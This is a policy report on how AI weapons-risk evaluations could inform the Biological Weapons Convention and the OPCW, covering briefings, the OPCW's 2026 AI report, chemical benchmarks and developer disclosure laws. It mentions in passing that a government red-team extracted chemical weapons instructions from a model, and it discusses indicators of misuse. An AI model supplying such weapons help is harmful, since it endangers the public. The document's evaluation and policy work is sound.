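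Grosse-Holz's appearance appears to be the closest any official from a body with the power to test AI models has come to briefing the BWC's members. Under the AI Act's confidentiality rules, the Office's staff can explain what developers must assess and what counts as adequate evidence, as long as they do not disclose a particular company's findings. Such explanations would still be useful to a government with no AI law, because its officials could learn what to ask a developer for.

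The online setting also avoided a procedural dispute, because objections to observers speaking at BWC meetings could not keep an EU official out of a UNIDIR webinar. The EU is not a member of the BWC and attends its meetings as an observer. In February 2026, Russia repeated its objections to letting observers address those meetings, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

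### The Paris workshop on safety institutes

A year earlier, on 11 February 2025, RAND and NTI had held a workshop in Paris for people from AI and biosecurity, beside the AI Action Summit. It was called "AI Safety Institutes and AIxBio Governance", with "AIxBio" meaning the intersection of AI and biology. *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) describes the participants as policymakers, technical experts and others from the public and private sectors of advanced industrial economies, a category that does not include most BWC members.

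About 25 people took part, according to RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*. They filled in questionnaires beforehand, then held three discussions on risk thresholds and safeguards, research priorities, and how their organisations could work together.

The participants' main advice was to stop arguing about broad scenarios and measure specific risks. They favoured "if–then" rules, which set in advance how to respond to a particular test result. Under such a rule, a developer might have to restrict access to a model if novices using it complete a proxy task at twice the rate of a control group. The participants also wanted organisations to develop testing methods together, build safe environments for proxy tasks, and share information between the AI and biosecurity communities without exposing private data.

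If–then rules would make briefings easier, because an institute could tell delegates that a model had crossed a known threshold without sharing the test. But delegates would first have to understand the threshold and have some reason to trust it. A group of 25 experts from rich countries can agree on a threshold much faster than the BWC's members can, but members not represented in the group may not feel bound by it.

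RAND says the BWC predates current AI and is "not well-suited" to the challenges AI creates. That criticism is fair for the treaty's institutions, but less fair for the ban itself. The eight actions RAND lists from the workshop include flexible "coalitions of the willing" and contact points at organisations such as the World Health Organization and UN institutes, but no role for the BWC or its support unit. UNIDIR is one of those institutes, and Zakaria, who co-wrote the workshop report, spoke at UNIDIR's session that November.

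### No sign of an institute at the Working Group

No AI safety institute appears to have addressed the Working Group itself, either in plenary or at a side event. Side events are talks that governments or other organisations hold around the official meetings. Several have been about AI, but none of the publicly named speakers came from an AI safety institute.

NTI held a briefing for delegates on 13 August 2025, during the Working Group's sixth session. The speakers were Ayodotun Bobadoye of the Global Emerging Pathogens Treatment Consortium, Nikki Teran of Emerging Technology Solutions, and Tse (NTI, *A Call to Action*, 2025). The briefing was about a statement from NTI's AIxBio Global Forum, which calls on governments, industry, scientists and funders to protect biology from misuse. The timing was good because the Working Group began its formal discussion of science and technology that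 day.

The United States organised two more. The first, on 15 December 2025, was held alongside the annual meeting of the treaty's members and covered an American presidential proposal on AI and BWC verification. Many details were unresolved, but CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) cites the presence of Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno as a sign that Washington took the proposal seriously. For the second, on 12 February 2026, the State Department invited an industry panel to discuss how AI could improve the BWC and how to manage the biological risks AI creates. It was the only side event that UNODA, the UN disarmament office, listed for that session. Using AI to detect treaty violations is a different task from testing whether a chatbot helps novices, and a delegate could attend several of these events without learning how anyone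 does that testing.

The public record is incomplete. The timetable in the United Nations' *BWC Working Group Meeting Side events* (2025) lists an event on "AI and the BWC" for 11 December 2025, but not its organiser or speakers. A government could also have included someone from its institute in its delegation without announcing it.

No government working paper appears to ask for an institute briefing either. Britain would be the obvious country to submit one. It sent the Working Group papers on advances in science and technology in 2023 and 2024, but none of the 25 most recent British titles in CBW Events' catalogue mentions AISI or a briefing. The catalogue is incomplete, and a paper might make the request in its text, but a government that strongly wanted institutes to take part would probably have made the request more prominent. At the August 2025 session, the only working paper on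 science came from Russia and set out principles for the advisory mechanism. When the August 2026 session opened, the only paper of any kind came from Iran and concerned attacks on medical and biological facilities.

### Who attends and what they can ask

UNIDIR invites government representatives and experts to register for its sessions but does not appear to have published attendance figures for the two on AI, so it is unclear how many of the BWC's 189 members sent anyone.

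Small delegations would gain the most from a briefing but have the least time to attend one. CBW Events found that a number of delegations at the August 2026 session had only one person available most of the time, and some could not follow all the small negotiating groups. They would have struggled to fit in a lunchtime talk on uplift studies. But the ISU had also brought 33 experts from developing countries to that session, with money from the EU and several governments. An evaluator who spoke in Geneva that week could have met many of them in person.

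The effect of even a well-attended briefing fades because diplomats change posts every few years. Before the 2022 review conference, several organisations worked hard to teach diplomats how scientific advice works. By February 2026, Richard Guthrie of CBW Events thought perhaps only a handful of those diplomats were still attending, and he could hear the inexperience in some of the speeches. Someone would therefore have to repeat even an excellent AISI presentation at least every couple of years, with new results.

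Delegates at the UNIDIR sessions can question the speakers, which they can't do with a published report. Guthrie also points out that experts' advice depends heavily on how the question is worded, and that experts may know context the questioner has missed. For example, a delegate might ask whether AI can make a biological weapon, and an evaluator could suggest asking instead which steps a novice fails at and whether a model helps with those.

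How much delegates can learn by asking questions depends on who is speaking. A policy researcher can explain a published figure, but often cannot say how hard the testers tried to get good answers from the model or why they chose a particular proxy task. Someone who ran the test would know but might not have permission to say. Four speakers in 90 minutes also leave little time to pursue a vague answer, and the speakers have no duty to follow up in writing. A session with one evaluator and one virologist would probably allow better questions than a panel of four.

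### Who chooses the speakers

UNIDIR and the ISU organise the technical briefs, and whoever hosts a side event picks its panel, so it is easy to bring in the right person. UNIDIR first announced the February session with three speakers and later added Chaudhry. By contrast, under the October 2025 draft, anyone joining the science panel's smaller committee would need a government's nomination and the review conference's approval.

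The organisers can still choose an unbalanced set of speakers. For February they wanted views from regulators, civil society, different regions and the Global South. That mix was sensible for a discussion of governance, but it did not require anyone to present test results. The organisers also draw on a small circle, and Tse spoke at both NTI's event and UNIDIR's. If delegates hear only from people who already think the risk is serious, sceptical delegates can dismiss the briefing as advocacy. Inviting an evaluator whose study found no uplift would make the series more credible.

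An institute's staff work for a government, so Russia or Iran might treat a presentation by AISI as a statement of British policy. A joint presentation by institutes from two countries that do not usually agree would be more persuasive, but both governments would have to approve it.

### Effect on the negotiated text

The November panel had a good chance to influence the negotiations because Nelson tied her proposals to numbered paragraphs of the draft, which delegates were about to spend a week discussing. But by then they had little interest in new ideas. The December session dealt only with wording, and delegates raised very few new points on its fourth day, according to CBW Events' *A visit from the High Representative and a modest change of pace* (2025). By that night they had reached page 18 of 29 on their first reading. They closed the session the next day without a final report, according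 to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (2025).

Some delegates also oppose naming AI in the text. In August 2025 they told the Working Group that its recommendations should be "technology-agnostic", because a list of current worries would soon look dated. They have a point, since the BWC has lasted well partly because its ban does not depend on particular technologies. But that approach makes a detailed AI framework like Otim's a poor fit for the Working Group's report.

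Even modest additions can run into older disputes that a good briefing on AI would not settle, such as the one over the Tianjin guidelines, a set of biosecurity principles for scientists. Nelson had suggested extending codes of conduct to AI engineers, in a part of the draft that welcomed the guidelines. In August 2026 the United States proposed deleting the sentence that mentioned them. Iran wanted to "take note" of them, while China would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge".

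CBW Events' reports on the February and August 2026 sessions do not mention any delegation taking up Otim's framework. There is no good evidence that a briefing changed any minds, but the reports could have missed this because they are short summaries and much of the drafting took place in private.

Briefings are more likely to matter before governments have fixed their positions. UNIDIR (2026) reported a similar lesson from a discussion it held with the ISU in August, where speakers drew on the experience of the UN Secretary-General's scientific board. Scientific advice has an effect only after someone translates it for diplomats, and short papers and informal briefings help. If the Working Group adopts its report, governments will next need to decide what the science panel should study. An institute could send them two pages on how it tests models for biological risks and then answer questions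 online, months before the 2027 conference chooses the panel's themes.

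## The chemical weapons organisation's 2026 report on AI

The OPCW already has a standing board of scientists that advises governments, while the BWC's members are still negotiating one. In March 2026 the OPCW published a 120-page report on AI by one of the board's temporary working groups. The group made 16 recommendations, several of which would bring the OPCW into regular contact with AI developers. The group did not name AI safety institutes in any of its recommendations or ask developers for their test results.

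### How the board's advice reaches governments

Under the CWC, the OPCW's Director-General appoints the members of the Scientific Advisory Board in consultation with States Parties. Governments can suggest names, but the experts serve as individuals and must know a field relevant to the treaty. The Director-General can also set up temporary working groups on narrower questions and include people from outside the board. One government could block a topic on the BWC's planned panel, but the CWC gives no single state a formal veto of this kind. The Director-General could probably create a group on AI evaluations, with testers from several safety institutes, without a vote.

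The board's advice goes to the Director-General, who sends a written response to the Executive Council, a group of 41 member states that oversees the OPCW's work. The OPCW (2025) issued the response to the board's April 2025 meeting in June 2025. The board's recommendations are not binding. The Secretariat can carry out some of them within its current budget, but member states would have to approve any that needed a larger budget or a new mandate.

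### The working group and its mandate

The AI group worked from January to December 2025. According to its final report, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the 15 members came from 14 countries and included people from the board, universities, and the technology and chemical industries. They met twice in The Hague and once in Shanghai, with online meetings in between. They heard 13 presentations from invited experts, ten from group members and three from OPCW staff. The EU and the United States helped pay for the work, and China hosted the Shanghai meeting. Few organisations that deal with AI could get all three to support the same project, which is a good reason to involve the OPCW in testing.

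The group's terms of reference asked which warning signs could reveal misuse of AI and which existing safeguards could help prevent it. They also set six technical areas:

- predicting how to synthesise a chemical
- automated and remote laboratories
- the reliability of data
- predicting the properties of chemicals
- combining data from several sensors
- simulation and training.

Most of these areas involve specialised software that chemists or inspectors use. The group also discussed general-purpose models, which AI safety institutes spend most of their time testing, but did not treat them as a separate area.

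*Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, a slide presentation for the OPCW by Hotchkiss and Mousannif, describes the group's assessment as purely scientific and technical, with politics left to the Director-General and the member states. Half of the group's 16 recommendations deal with the OPCW's own tools, staff and training. For example, the group wants the Secretariat to use AI to process countries' declarations and to build a secure chatbot that inspectors can ask about equipment.

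### Monitoring and partnerships

The first recommendation is for the OPCW to keep monitoring AI now that the group has disbanded. It could do this through regular staff assessments, expert meetings, focus groups of the board, or a mixture, but the group did not say how often any of these should happen. An institute's evaluator could easily join an expert meeting or a focus group. The OPCW could call a meeting whenever a developer announced that a model might help with chemical weapons.

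In Recommendation 3, the group asks the Secretariat to strengthen its ties with UN bodies, governments, non-governmental organisations and others whose work overlaps with its own, so that it stays informed and can spot subjects that need more attention. Safety institutes would fit this description, and the group cites one, AISI, a few paragraphs earlier as an example of national work on AI security. It also describes the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The forum works on chemical risks among others and exists partly to share information, so it could put the OPCW in touch with several developers at once.

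Recommendation 5 goes further and calls for "strategic partnerships" with people who work on AI and chemistry, and with scientific publishers. The partnerships would encourage discussion between AI developers, chemists and arms control experts. The group says the benefit would be that developers learn about the treaty and the risks of AI, but it does not mention what the OPCW might learn from developers.

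The OPCW has used this approach with chemists for two decades, holding workshops with their professional societies and helping produce the Hague Ethical Guidelines, a set of principles for the responsible practice of chemistry. Such work can change what a profession considers acceptable, and AI engineers who have never heard of the CWC would probably benefit from it. But a developer could take part in the workshops and support the treaty without disclosing its chemical tests.

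### Vendors of synthesis-planning software

Recommendation 4 concerns software that works out how to make a chemical. Much of it uses retrosynthesis, which starts from the desired molecule and works backwards to simpler ingredients. Some vendors sell access online, others install the software on customers' computers, and some versions are free to download. The group wants the Secretariat to keep an up-to-date list of vendors, with special attention to products that anyone can use without an identity check. The OPCW would then contact the companies, explain the risks and encourage safeguards.

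The group's main example of the danger is a widely cited 2022 experiment in which researchers changed the settings of a commercial drug-discovery model to make it look for toxic molecules. The model generated tens of thousands that it predicted would be highly poisonous, including some related to known chemical weapons. The group notes that making such a chemical has historically required the right ingredients and equipment, as well as hands-on experience of troubleshooting and scaling up. It thinks planning software can lower some of these barriers by suggesting synthesis routes and reaction conditions.

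A vendor list would be cheap and useful, but it has two weaknesses. A public version would show potential poisoners which products don't vet their users, so the OPCW should probably keep part of it confidential. The list could also miss the most widely used products. A general-purpose chatbot can answer questions about synthesis and may be able to operate specialist software for the user, but its developer isn't obviously a vendor of "AI-enabled synthesis and retrosynthesis platforms", so the Secretariat would have to decide to include companies such as OpenAI and Google.

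### Signs of misuse

Under recommendation 6, the OPCW would write a list of indicators to help national authorities recognise misuse of AI, possibly through workshops with experts from member states. The group suggests four:

- someone acquires or makes toxic or treaty-listed chemicals, or new variants of them, without a legitimate reason
- a synthesis platform receives unusual patterns of queries
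- a user sends sensitive queries through an anonymous connection
- someone rapidly develops new ingredients or intermediate chemicals.

Police and customs officers already look for the first. Only the company that runs the platform can see the second and third, so a national authority would need the company to report them. Nobody would see them if the user had downloaded the software and ran it on a private computer.

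False alarms would be a serious problem too, because drug companies and toxicologists do many of these things every day. Suppose a platform has a million users, ten of whom want a weapon, and its alarm flags nine of those ten and 1 per cent of everyone else. The alarm would flag about 10,000 people, fewer than one in a thousand of them dangerous. An authority would need other evidence, such as a purchase of ingredients, before it could sensibly act.

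AI safety institutes could improve the list because their red-teamers know what persistent attempts to get dangerous help look like. One institute has already contributed indirectly. When the group discussed suspicious behaviour by users, it drew on draft guidance that the US AI Safety Institute (since renamed) had published in January 2025. The guidance was public, so the OPCW needed no agreement with the institute to use it.

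### How close the group came to proposing tests

In its discussion of misuse, the group considered other researchers' proposal that developers use "red-flag" tests to find out whether a biological AI model could significantly help someone cause great harm. The group thought that vendors of synthesis-planning software might run similar tests before releasing a product, as well as check users' identities and block requests for prohibited chemicals. This is the closest the group came to the work of AI safety institutes. Recommendation 4 reduces the idea to promoting "active governance approaches", and the discussion does not suggest that vendors send their results to the OPCW.

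The group accepted that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, but suggested that it contribute to certification standards, the requirements a product must meet before an independent body approves it. This is one of the report's more promising ideas. If a standard for chemistry software included a red-flag test, the OPCW's chemists could help decide what the test measured, even if they never saw a company's results.

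Two other recommendations would lead the OPCW to do some testing itself. Recommendation 2 calls for technical assessments and practical exercises on automated laboratories, including cloud laboratories, where customers send instructions over the internet and robots carry out the experiment. A RAND study that the group cites found 15 organisations offering this service. Recommendation 14 asks the Secretariat to explore using AI to map chemicals that resemble known weapons and to look for ways of making weapons from ingredients the treaty does not control.

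The Secretariat could then compare its own findings with a developer's claims. But it would also collect dangerous information, since a list of gaps in the controls would help anyone trying to evade them, and it would need new staff. The group recommends that the Secretariat seek to hire data scientists and software engineers (recommendation 10), which suggests that the present staff could not easily judge a technical file from an AI company.

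### The response to the report

The Director-General presented the report to the Executive Council on 10 March 2026. It was already on the OPCW's website, but the board still had to formally adopt it and the Director-General still had to endorse it, according to OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). The Director-General called it a relevant document and a basis for further discussion, and highlighted its material on automated laboratories, data, AI governance, the prediction of molecular properties, and training.

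The next day, Korczynski (2026), speaking for Germany in *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski*, called the recommendations well balanced and looked forward to "concrete steps" by the Secretariat. Germany also welcomed the creation of a post for an AI adviser. It mentioned the post straight after describing how AI could find patterns in the OPCW's data and in public information, so the adviser may work mainly on the OPCW's own use of AI. Still, safety institutes would now have an obvious person to contact at the OPCW. Attas (2026), speaking for the EU and 13 other countries in *Statement of the European Union*, welcomed the board's and the Secretariat's work on the risks and opportunities of AI.

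These statements are polite and general, and neither Germany nor the Director-General mentioned testing AI models. No endorsement or formal response to the report appears to have become public by early December 2026. The OPCW may have addressed the report in a document on the board's wider work. It also had more urgent matters in March, including undeclared chemical weapons sites in Syria and a growing number of alleged attacks in Ukraine.

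The OPCW's known contact with large AI companies came before the working group existed. In April 2024 the Director-General invited ten outside experts to The Hague to explain what AI could do and how it was likely to develop. AiXist Consortium (2025), a non-governmental group concerned with extreme risks from AI, says that IBM, Google DeepMind and Accenture took part. The working group's report confirms the meeting and the number of experts but does not name their employers. That October the OPCW and Morocco held a conference on AI in Rabat, with 190 participants from 46 member states. The report lists governments, international and non-governmental organisations, academia and the chemical industry among those present, but not AI companies.

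There appears to be no public record of the OPCW meeting Anthropic, OpenAI or any AI safety institute in the nine months after the report came out. They could easily have talked privately, especially as AI companies have begun to recruit chemical weapons specialists. But informal contact between specialists can end when one of them changes jobs.

### A proposal to pool experts and benchmarks

Three researchers at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, want the OPCW to do more. Their paper, *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), focuses mainly on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. They wrote it in July 2025, while the OPCW's group was still at work, and it appeared as a preprint in February 2026. They suggest that international bodies such as the OPCW could help countries share information about AI and weapons, develop common benchmarks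 and agree on how to assess threats. These bodies might also pool experts, data, tools and emergency funding from their member states.

The paper does not explain who would write the benchmarks, pay for them or keep the questions secret. In a modest version, OPCW chemists might identify the steps at which people trying to make a chemical weapon usually fail. They and evaluators from several safety institutes would then design a harmless proxy task for each step. The institutes would run the tests in their own countries and give the OPCW only a broad result, such as whether a model had passed an agreed threshold. Governments could then compare models without seeing the questions or the answers.

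The OPCW's inspectors have spent years in weapons plants and know from experience which parts of making chemical weapons are difficult. Few AI companies have anyone with that experience. The inspectors would share what they know with the AI safety institutes, which in return would supply the knowledge of AI that the OPCW lacks.

Agreeing on the details would be much harder. A harmless proxy task can still be dangerous to share if it reveals which step matters most. Some member states now accuse each other of using chemical weapons, and Russia and Britain would be unlikely to share a set of secret test questions. The Director-General could start with a small group of experts serving as individuals, as in the AI group, but the institutes' governments would have to let their staff take part.

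Open-weight models would be a good starting point, although Özcan and colleagues don't make this argument. The OPCW could download them without the developers' permission, as the American centre did with GLM-5.2. With a few evaluators on loan, it could test the most capable open-weight models and report to its members in general terms. These models are some months behind the best commercial ones, so the results would be a late warning about the most advanced systems. They would still be timely for the open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released.

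Özcan and colleagues also suggest that AI safety institutes could learn from the OPCW by setting up boards of chemists and biologists, modelled on its Scientific Advisory Board, to keep their evaluations realistic. They illustrate the need with two 2025 reports on AI and biology. The US National Academies looked at specialised design tools and sounded fairly unconcerned, while RAND looked at chatbots and was much more worried. Both agreed that AI could not yet make a biological weapon without human expertise. How urgent the problem seemed would have depended on which report someone read, and the same could happen in chemistry, where the OPCW's group and the safety institutes have concentrated on different tools.

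### Biology as a stand-in for chemistry

Critics say there are too few chemical test results to share. In *Mind the Chemical Gap*, a blog post about the OPCW's report, osint4cbrne argues that developers measure biological risk carefully and assume that chemical risk is similar. The post cites OpenAI's safety framework, which puts biological and chemical abilities in one category and uses biological tests to decide when a model has reached a dangerous level. It also cites a RAND exercise that gave 27 models eight tests of biological knowledge.

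The post appears to be wrong to attribute this complaint to the OPCW and to call the report the first "treaty-level acknowledgement" of the problem. The report's summary, its 16 recommendations and its main discussion of misuse do not say that AI evaluations use biology as a substitute for chemistry. The group's closest remark was that red-flag tests designed for biological tools might also suit chemical ones, which is a suggestion about what vendors could do. The post also quotes "independent commentary on the report" from a source dated November 2025, four months before the report came out.

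The complaint still deserves attention because chemical and biological weapons need different ingredients, equipment and suppliers. Someone growing a pathogen can start with a tiny sample, while someone making a nerve agent has to obtain enough of each ingredient and survive handling the product. A model could therefore be very good at helping with one kind of weapon and mediocre at helping with the other.

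Developers can reasonably test for biological risks first, because disease can spread by itself and the worst biological attack could kill far more people than the worst chemical one. If a company applies the same safeguards to both subjects as soon as a model becomes dangerous in biology, it also protects against chemical misuse, perhaps earlier than necessary. This approach fails if a model becomes dangerous in chemistry first, or if the safeguards work less well against chemical requests.

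The second failure now seems more likely. The models that companies released with extra safeguards in 2025 have already triggered the biological warning. The question now is whether those safeguards stop chemical requests, which a biology score does not measure. This is worth checking because AISI succeeded in extracting instructions for chemical weapons.

Chemical tests do exist. The osint4cbrne post lists several, and the main ones measure knowledge, reasoning or willingness to answer:

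| Test | What the model has to do | What a score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, chemistry section | Answer multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to chemical weapons | Whether a user could apply the knowledge in a laboratory |
| ChemBench | Answer questions that require knowledge of chemistry and reasoning | Whether skill at ordinary chemistry carries over to weapons |
| ChemSafetyBench | Respond to more than 30,000 prompts on the properties, legality and synthesis of chemicals | Whether a persistent user could get around a refusal |
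| SoSBench | Respond to 3,000 prompts based on regulations, in six risky scientific fields including chemistry | How much an answer would help someone who received it |

Some testers also set a separate limit for chemistry. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 risk analysis set its limit for hazardous chemical knowledge at 43.3 per cent, the score of human experts on the WMDP questions. Each question has four options, so a person would score about 25 per cent by guessing alone, and could match the experts by knowing roughly a quarter of the answers and guessing the rest. A model can exceed the limit by remembering facts that a working chemist would look up, so doing so is weak evidence that it could help make a weapon.

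Governments and companies may have better chemical tests that they do not publish, but the OPCW cannot use them unless they are shared with it. The public tests provide little information about the practical difficulties that its working group described.

### Tests that would be useful to the OPCW

An uplift study in chemistry would be the most direct improvement. Researchers could ask volunteers to plan the production of an ordinary industrial compound and solve the problems that come up. OPCW chemists would choose a compound that poses similar difficulties to a weapon, but not so similar that the exercise would teach anyone how to make one. Graders could score troubleshooting separately from factual recall, because the working group expects practical experience to matter most in troubleshooting.

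The OPCW would also need tests of several tools used together. The working group was concerned that someone could design a molecule with AI and have a remote laboratory make it, without handling the ingredients. Testing only the chatbot would miss this risk. With the laboratory's consent, evaluators could order a harmless substance that they had marked in advance as forbidden, and see whether the software or the staff stopped the order.

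osint4cbrne proposes something different, a test of whether AI can help analysts find a secret weapons programme. The model would receive pieces of public information, such as customs records, satellite images and company filings, some from documented weapons cases and some from innocent factories. Suppose there were 20 real cases and 80 innocent ones, and the model flagged 25, of which 15 were real. It would have found 75 per cent of the real cases, and 60 per cent of its alarms would have been correct. Outside the test, where almost every factory is innocent, a far smaller share of its alarms would be correct.

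The OPCW may soon need such a test itself. Recommendation 8 suggests using AI to look for anomalies in declarations and search public data, and the working group warned that an adversary could design a chemical to fool AI-based detectors. But confirmed weapons cases are rare, so the test might have too few examples to be reliable. The blog expresses only moderate confidence that the test is the right remedy, and less confidence that it would improve results in practice.

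The test would at least be easier to share than most weapons-related tests of AI models, since it requires no instructions for making anything. AI safety institutes know how to design fair tests of models, and OPCW analysts know what a suspicious shipment looks like, so they could build it together without asking any company for confidential results. But the test would not measure whether a new model could help someone make a nerve agent, so the OPCW would still depend on the developers and the institutes for that information.

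## Proposals to make AI developers report weapons tests to an outside body

The OPCW's 2026 report encourages the organisation to build partnerships with AI developers, but a company can decline, or take part without disclosing test results. In April 2026 Javaid Iqbal Sofi, a public policy researcher at Virginia Tech, proposed requiring developers to submit their evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to an outside body with the expertise to judge them. Sofi also wants formal, lasting channels between developers and institutions such as the OPCW, and rules that bind the whole industry.

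### The argument for compulsion

Sofi starts from the companies' advertisements for weapons specialists. The person Anthropic hires will design tests of what its models can do with chemical weapons and explosives, and lead a rapid response when the company detects a rise in dangerous queries. Applicants need at least five years' experience in defence against such weapons. Sofi compares the job to that of verification officers at an international body, who work under a treaty and answer to governments. Anthropic's specialist will instead answer to a chief executive and a board in a competitive market, who can overrule or dismiss the specialist. Sofi argues that the industry is building its own arms control "with no accountability to any institution beyond itself".

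Sofi doubts that such arrangements will last, citing Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not show adequate safeguards before a model crossed a danger threshold. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, replaced that promise with non-binding public goals. Anthropic said that unilateral commitments do not work if competitors don't make equivalent ones. Sofi accepts this reasoning and concludes that only outside rules that apply to everyone will last.

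The example is better evidence about promises to pause than about testing. Although Version 3.0 weakened Anthropic's promise to stop development, it committed the company to more disclosure through regular risk reports and, in high-risk cases, outside expert review. Publishing a worrying result hurts a company less than halting development does. But competition can also affect testing, because a thorough uplift study takes months and may delay a release.

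Sofi also says that the companies' specialists have no counterparts in government with comparable technical depth. This seems inconsistent with the existence of AISI and the American centre, though it is a fair description of the treaty bodies. He doesn't specify which organisation would be the outside body, whether it would receive full test records or summaries, or what it could do about a bad result. The OPCW has expertise in chemistry but no mandate for viruses or reactors, so a single recipient for all four kinds of weapon would have to be a national regulator or a new agency.

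### What developers must report now

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 as the first state law to require standard safety disclosures from frontier developers, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk to include expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Large developers must publish summaries of how they assessed that risk and what they found. The EU's code of practice lists the same weapons as one of four risks that its signatories must assess. Sofi therefore understates the rules in saying that the laws as of April 2026 required developers to publish a risk framework and that none specifically dealt with weapons evaluations.

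| | California: SB 53 | EU: AI Act and code of practice | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | In force since 1 January 2026 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| Weapons tests | Published summary of assessments and results for each new model | Report on each new model from companies that signed the code; the EU AI Office can demand documents from others | Published summary, as in California |
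| Other reports | Summaries of risks from the company's own use of its models; serious incidents within 15 days | Serious incidents | Summaries of risks from the company's own use of its models; serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Official recipient | Office of Emergency Services | EU AI Office | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| What the recipient may pass on | Incident reports and employees' warnings, to state bodies and the federal government | Confidential information, to foreign regulators with a confidentiality arrangement | Incident reports and internal-use summaries, to "other governmental entities" |

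OPCW staff can read the summaries that California requires companies to post online. The confidential reports could be more useful. A company may use a model internally months before releasing it, so a summary of the model's risks would give early warning. The law lets California's emergency office forward incident reports and employees' warnings, but it does not list internal-use summaries among the documents the office may forward, or any international body among the recipients. A federal agency that received an incident report could still tell the OPCW.

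Incident reports would usually come too late, because an incident involving weapons essentially means that somebody has already been harmed. A test in which a model gives excellent advice on nerve agents does not count as an incident.

California's definition of catastrophic risk also suits biology better than chemistry. It covers only incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over a billion dollars of damage, and it excludes information already publicly accessible in similar form. These limits are a sensible way to keep out trivial results, but they could also lead a developer to conclude that a worrying chemical result was not reportable, because many chemical attacks would fall below those thresholds and much of the relevant chemistry has been in print for decades. The law also lets companies choose their own tests, so they can keep using biology as a stand-in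 for chemistry.

New York copied most of this. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amendments cut the maximum penalty from 10 million dollars to 1 million for a first violation and from 30 million to 3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Legislators who wanted companies to hand over full weapons tests would probably face similar pressure.

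New York's law is more useful for a scheme like Sofi's in two respects. First, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) lets the new office pass internal-use summaries, as well as incident reports, to "governmental entities". Federal agencies clearly qualify. A lawyer could argue that the OPCW, an organisation of governments, does too, but a state financial regulator is unlikely to try this without asking the federal government. Second, the office can impose extra reporting duties by regulation, under powers that Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes as broad. It could probably demand full chemical and biological evaluations without another vote in the legislature. This may be the quickest way to make disclosure compulsory in the United States, although the results would go to a department that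 normally supervises banks and insurers.

The EU AI Office receives the most detail of the three. The Act lets the European Commission exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries, but the OPCW is not a country's regulator, so this provision does not obviously cover it.

Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American think tank AEI, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A statute that listed the required weapons tests would become outdated. Sofi's scheme doesn't need such a list, because a law could require companies to hand over whatever weapons tests they had run.

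Congress may go further than the states. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models but would override state AI laws. By early December there were three other proposals, none of which would override stronger state laws. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with an evaluation system for advanced models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months. The White House has given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues' account does not suggest a role for a treaty body.

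### From a developer to the OPCW

Suppose a company finds that its new model can help a trained chemist get past a step where weapon-makers usually fail. Under a compulsory scheme built on the CWC, the company would report the result to a regulator, which would pass it to the country's National Authority, which would then pass it to the OPCW.

Companies' handover of test results to governments has a legal basis in the EU and a partial one in the US states with frontier AI laws. Britain and the American federal institute still rely on voluntary access. Elsewhere, legislators would mostly have to write new law. They could cite Article VII of the CWC, which requires countries to apply the treaty's bans to people and companies. That article supports a reporting law but doesn't require one, because a country can comply by making chemical weapons a crime.

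Sending the result from the regulator to the National Authority is usually an administrative matter, unless the reporting law contains a secrecy clause. In the United States, the State Department acts as the National Authority, and the Commerce Department already collects the chemical industry's declarations. If Congress put the AI regulator in Commerce, the same department would hold both kinds of information. The EU would have more difficulty because it is not a member of the CWC and so has no National Authority. The AI Office would have to send the result to an EU member state, probably under a new provision in the AI Act.

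The channel from the National Authority to the OPCW already exists, and a government could use it tomorrow to volunteer a finding. The compulsory part is missing. Besides their declarations, members must tell the OPCW what laws they have passed to carry out the treaty, but neither duty covers tests of AI models, so the members would have to agree on something new. They have three options:

- **A conference decision** could ask every government to report on its developers' chemical weapons tests. It would need a two-thirds majority if there was no consensus. A government that ignored it would face criticism but would not clearly be breaking the treaty.
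- **A technical change to the treaty's annexes** takes effect if the Executive Council recommends it and no member objects within 90 days. If somebody objects, the conference decides. Members used this procedure in 2019 to add the Novichok nerve agents to the list of controlled chemicals. It covers only administrative and technical matters, and a new duty to report on software would be hard to pass off as one.
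- **A formal amendment** could create a clear legal duty, but a single vote against it at the amendment conference would defeat it.

A conference decision combined with national laws looks like the only realistic option. Not all 193 members would need to legislate, because few of them are home to a frontier developer. An American law alone would cover most of the leading companies.

Even then, the OPCW would gain information but no power over a model's release. Only the government at the start of the reporting chain could order a company to delay the release.

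### Why the BWC offers no equivalent

The same chain would be incomplete for a biological result. A legislature could cite the BWC in a reporting law, but the treaty does not require members to designate a National Authority. It also has no rules for protecting confidential business information and no organisation with a mandate to receive such information. At the 2027 review conference, members could add a form on AI evaluations to their yearly reports, but only by consensus. Those reports go to every member, and many governments publish theirs, so they are unsuitable for sensitive test results.

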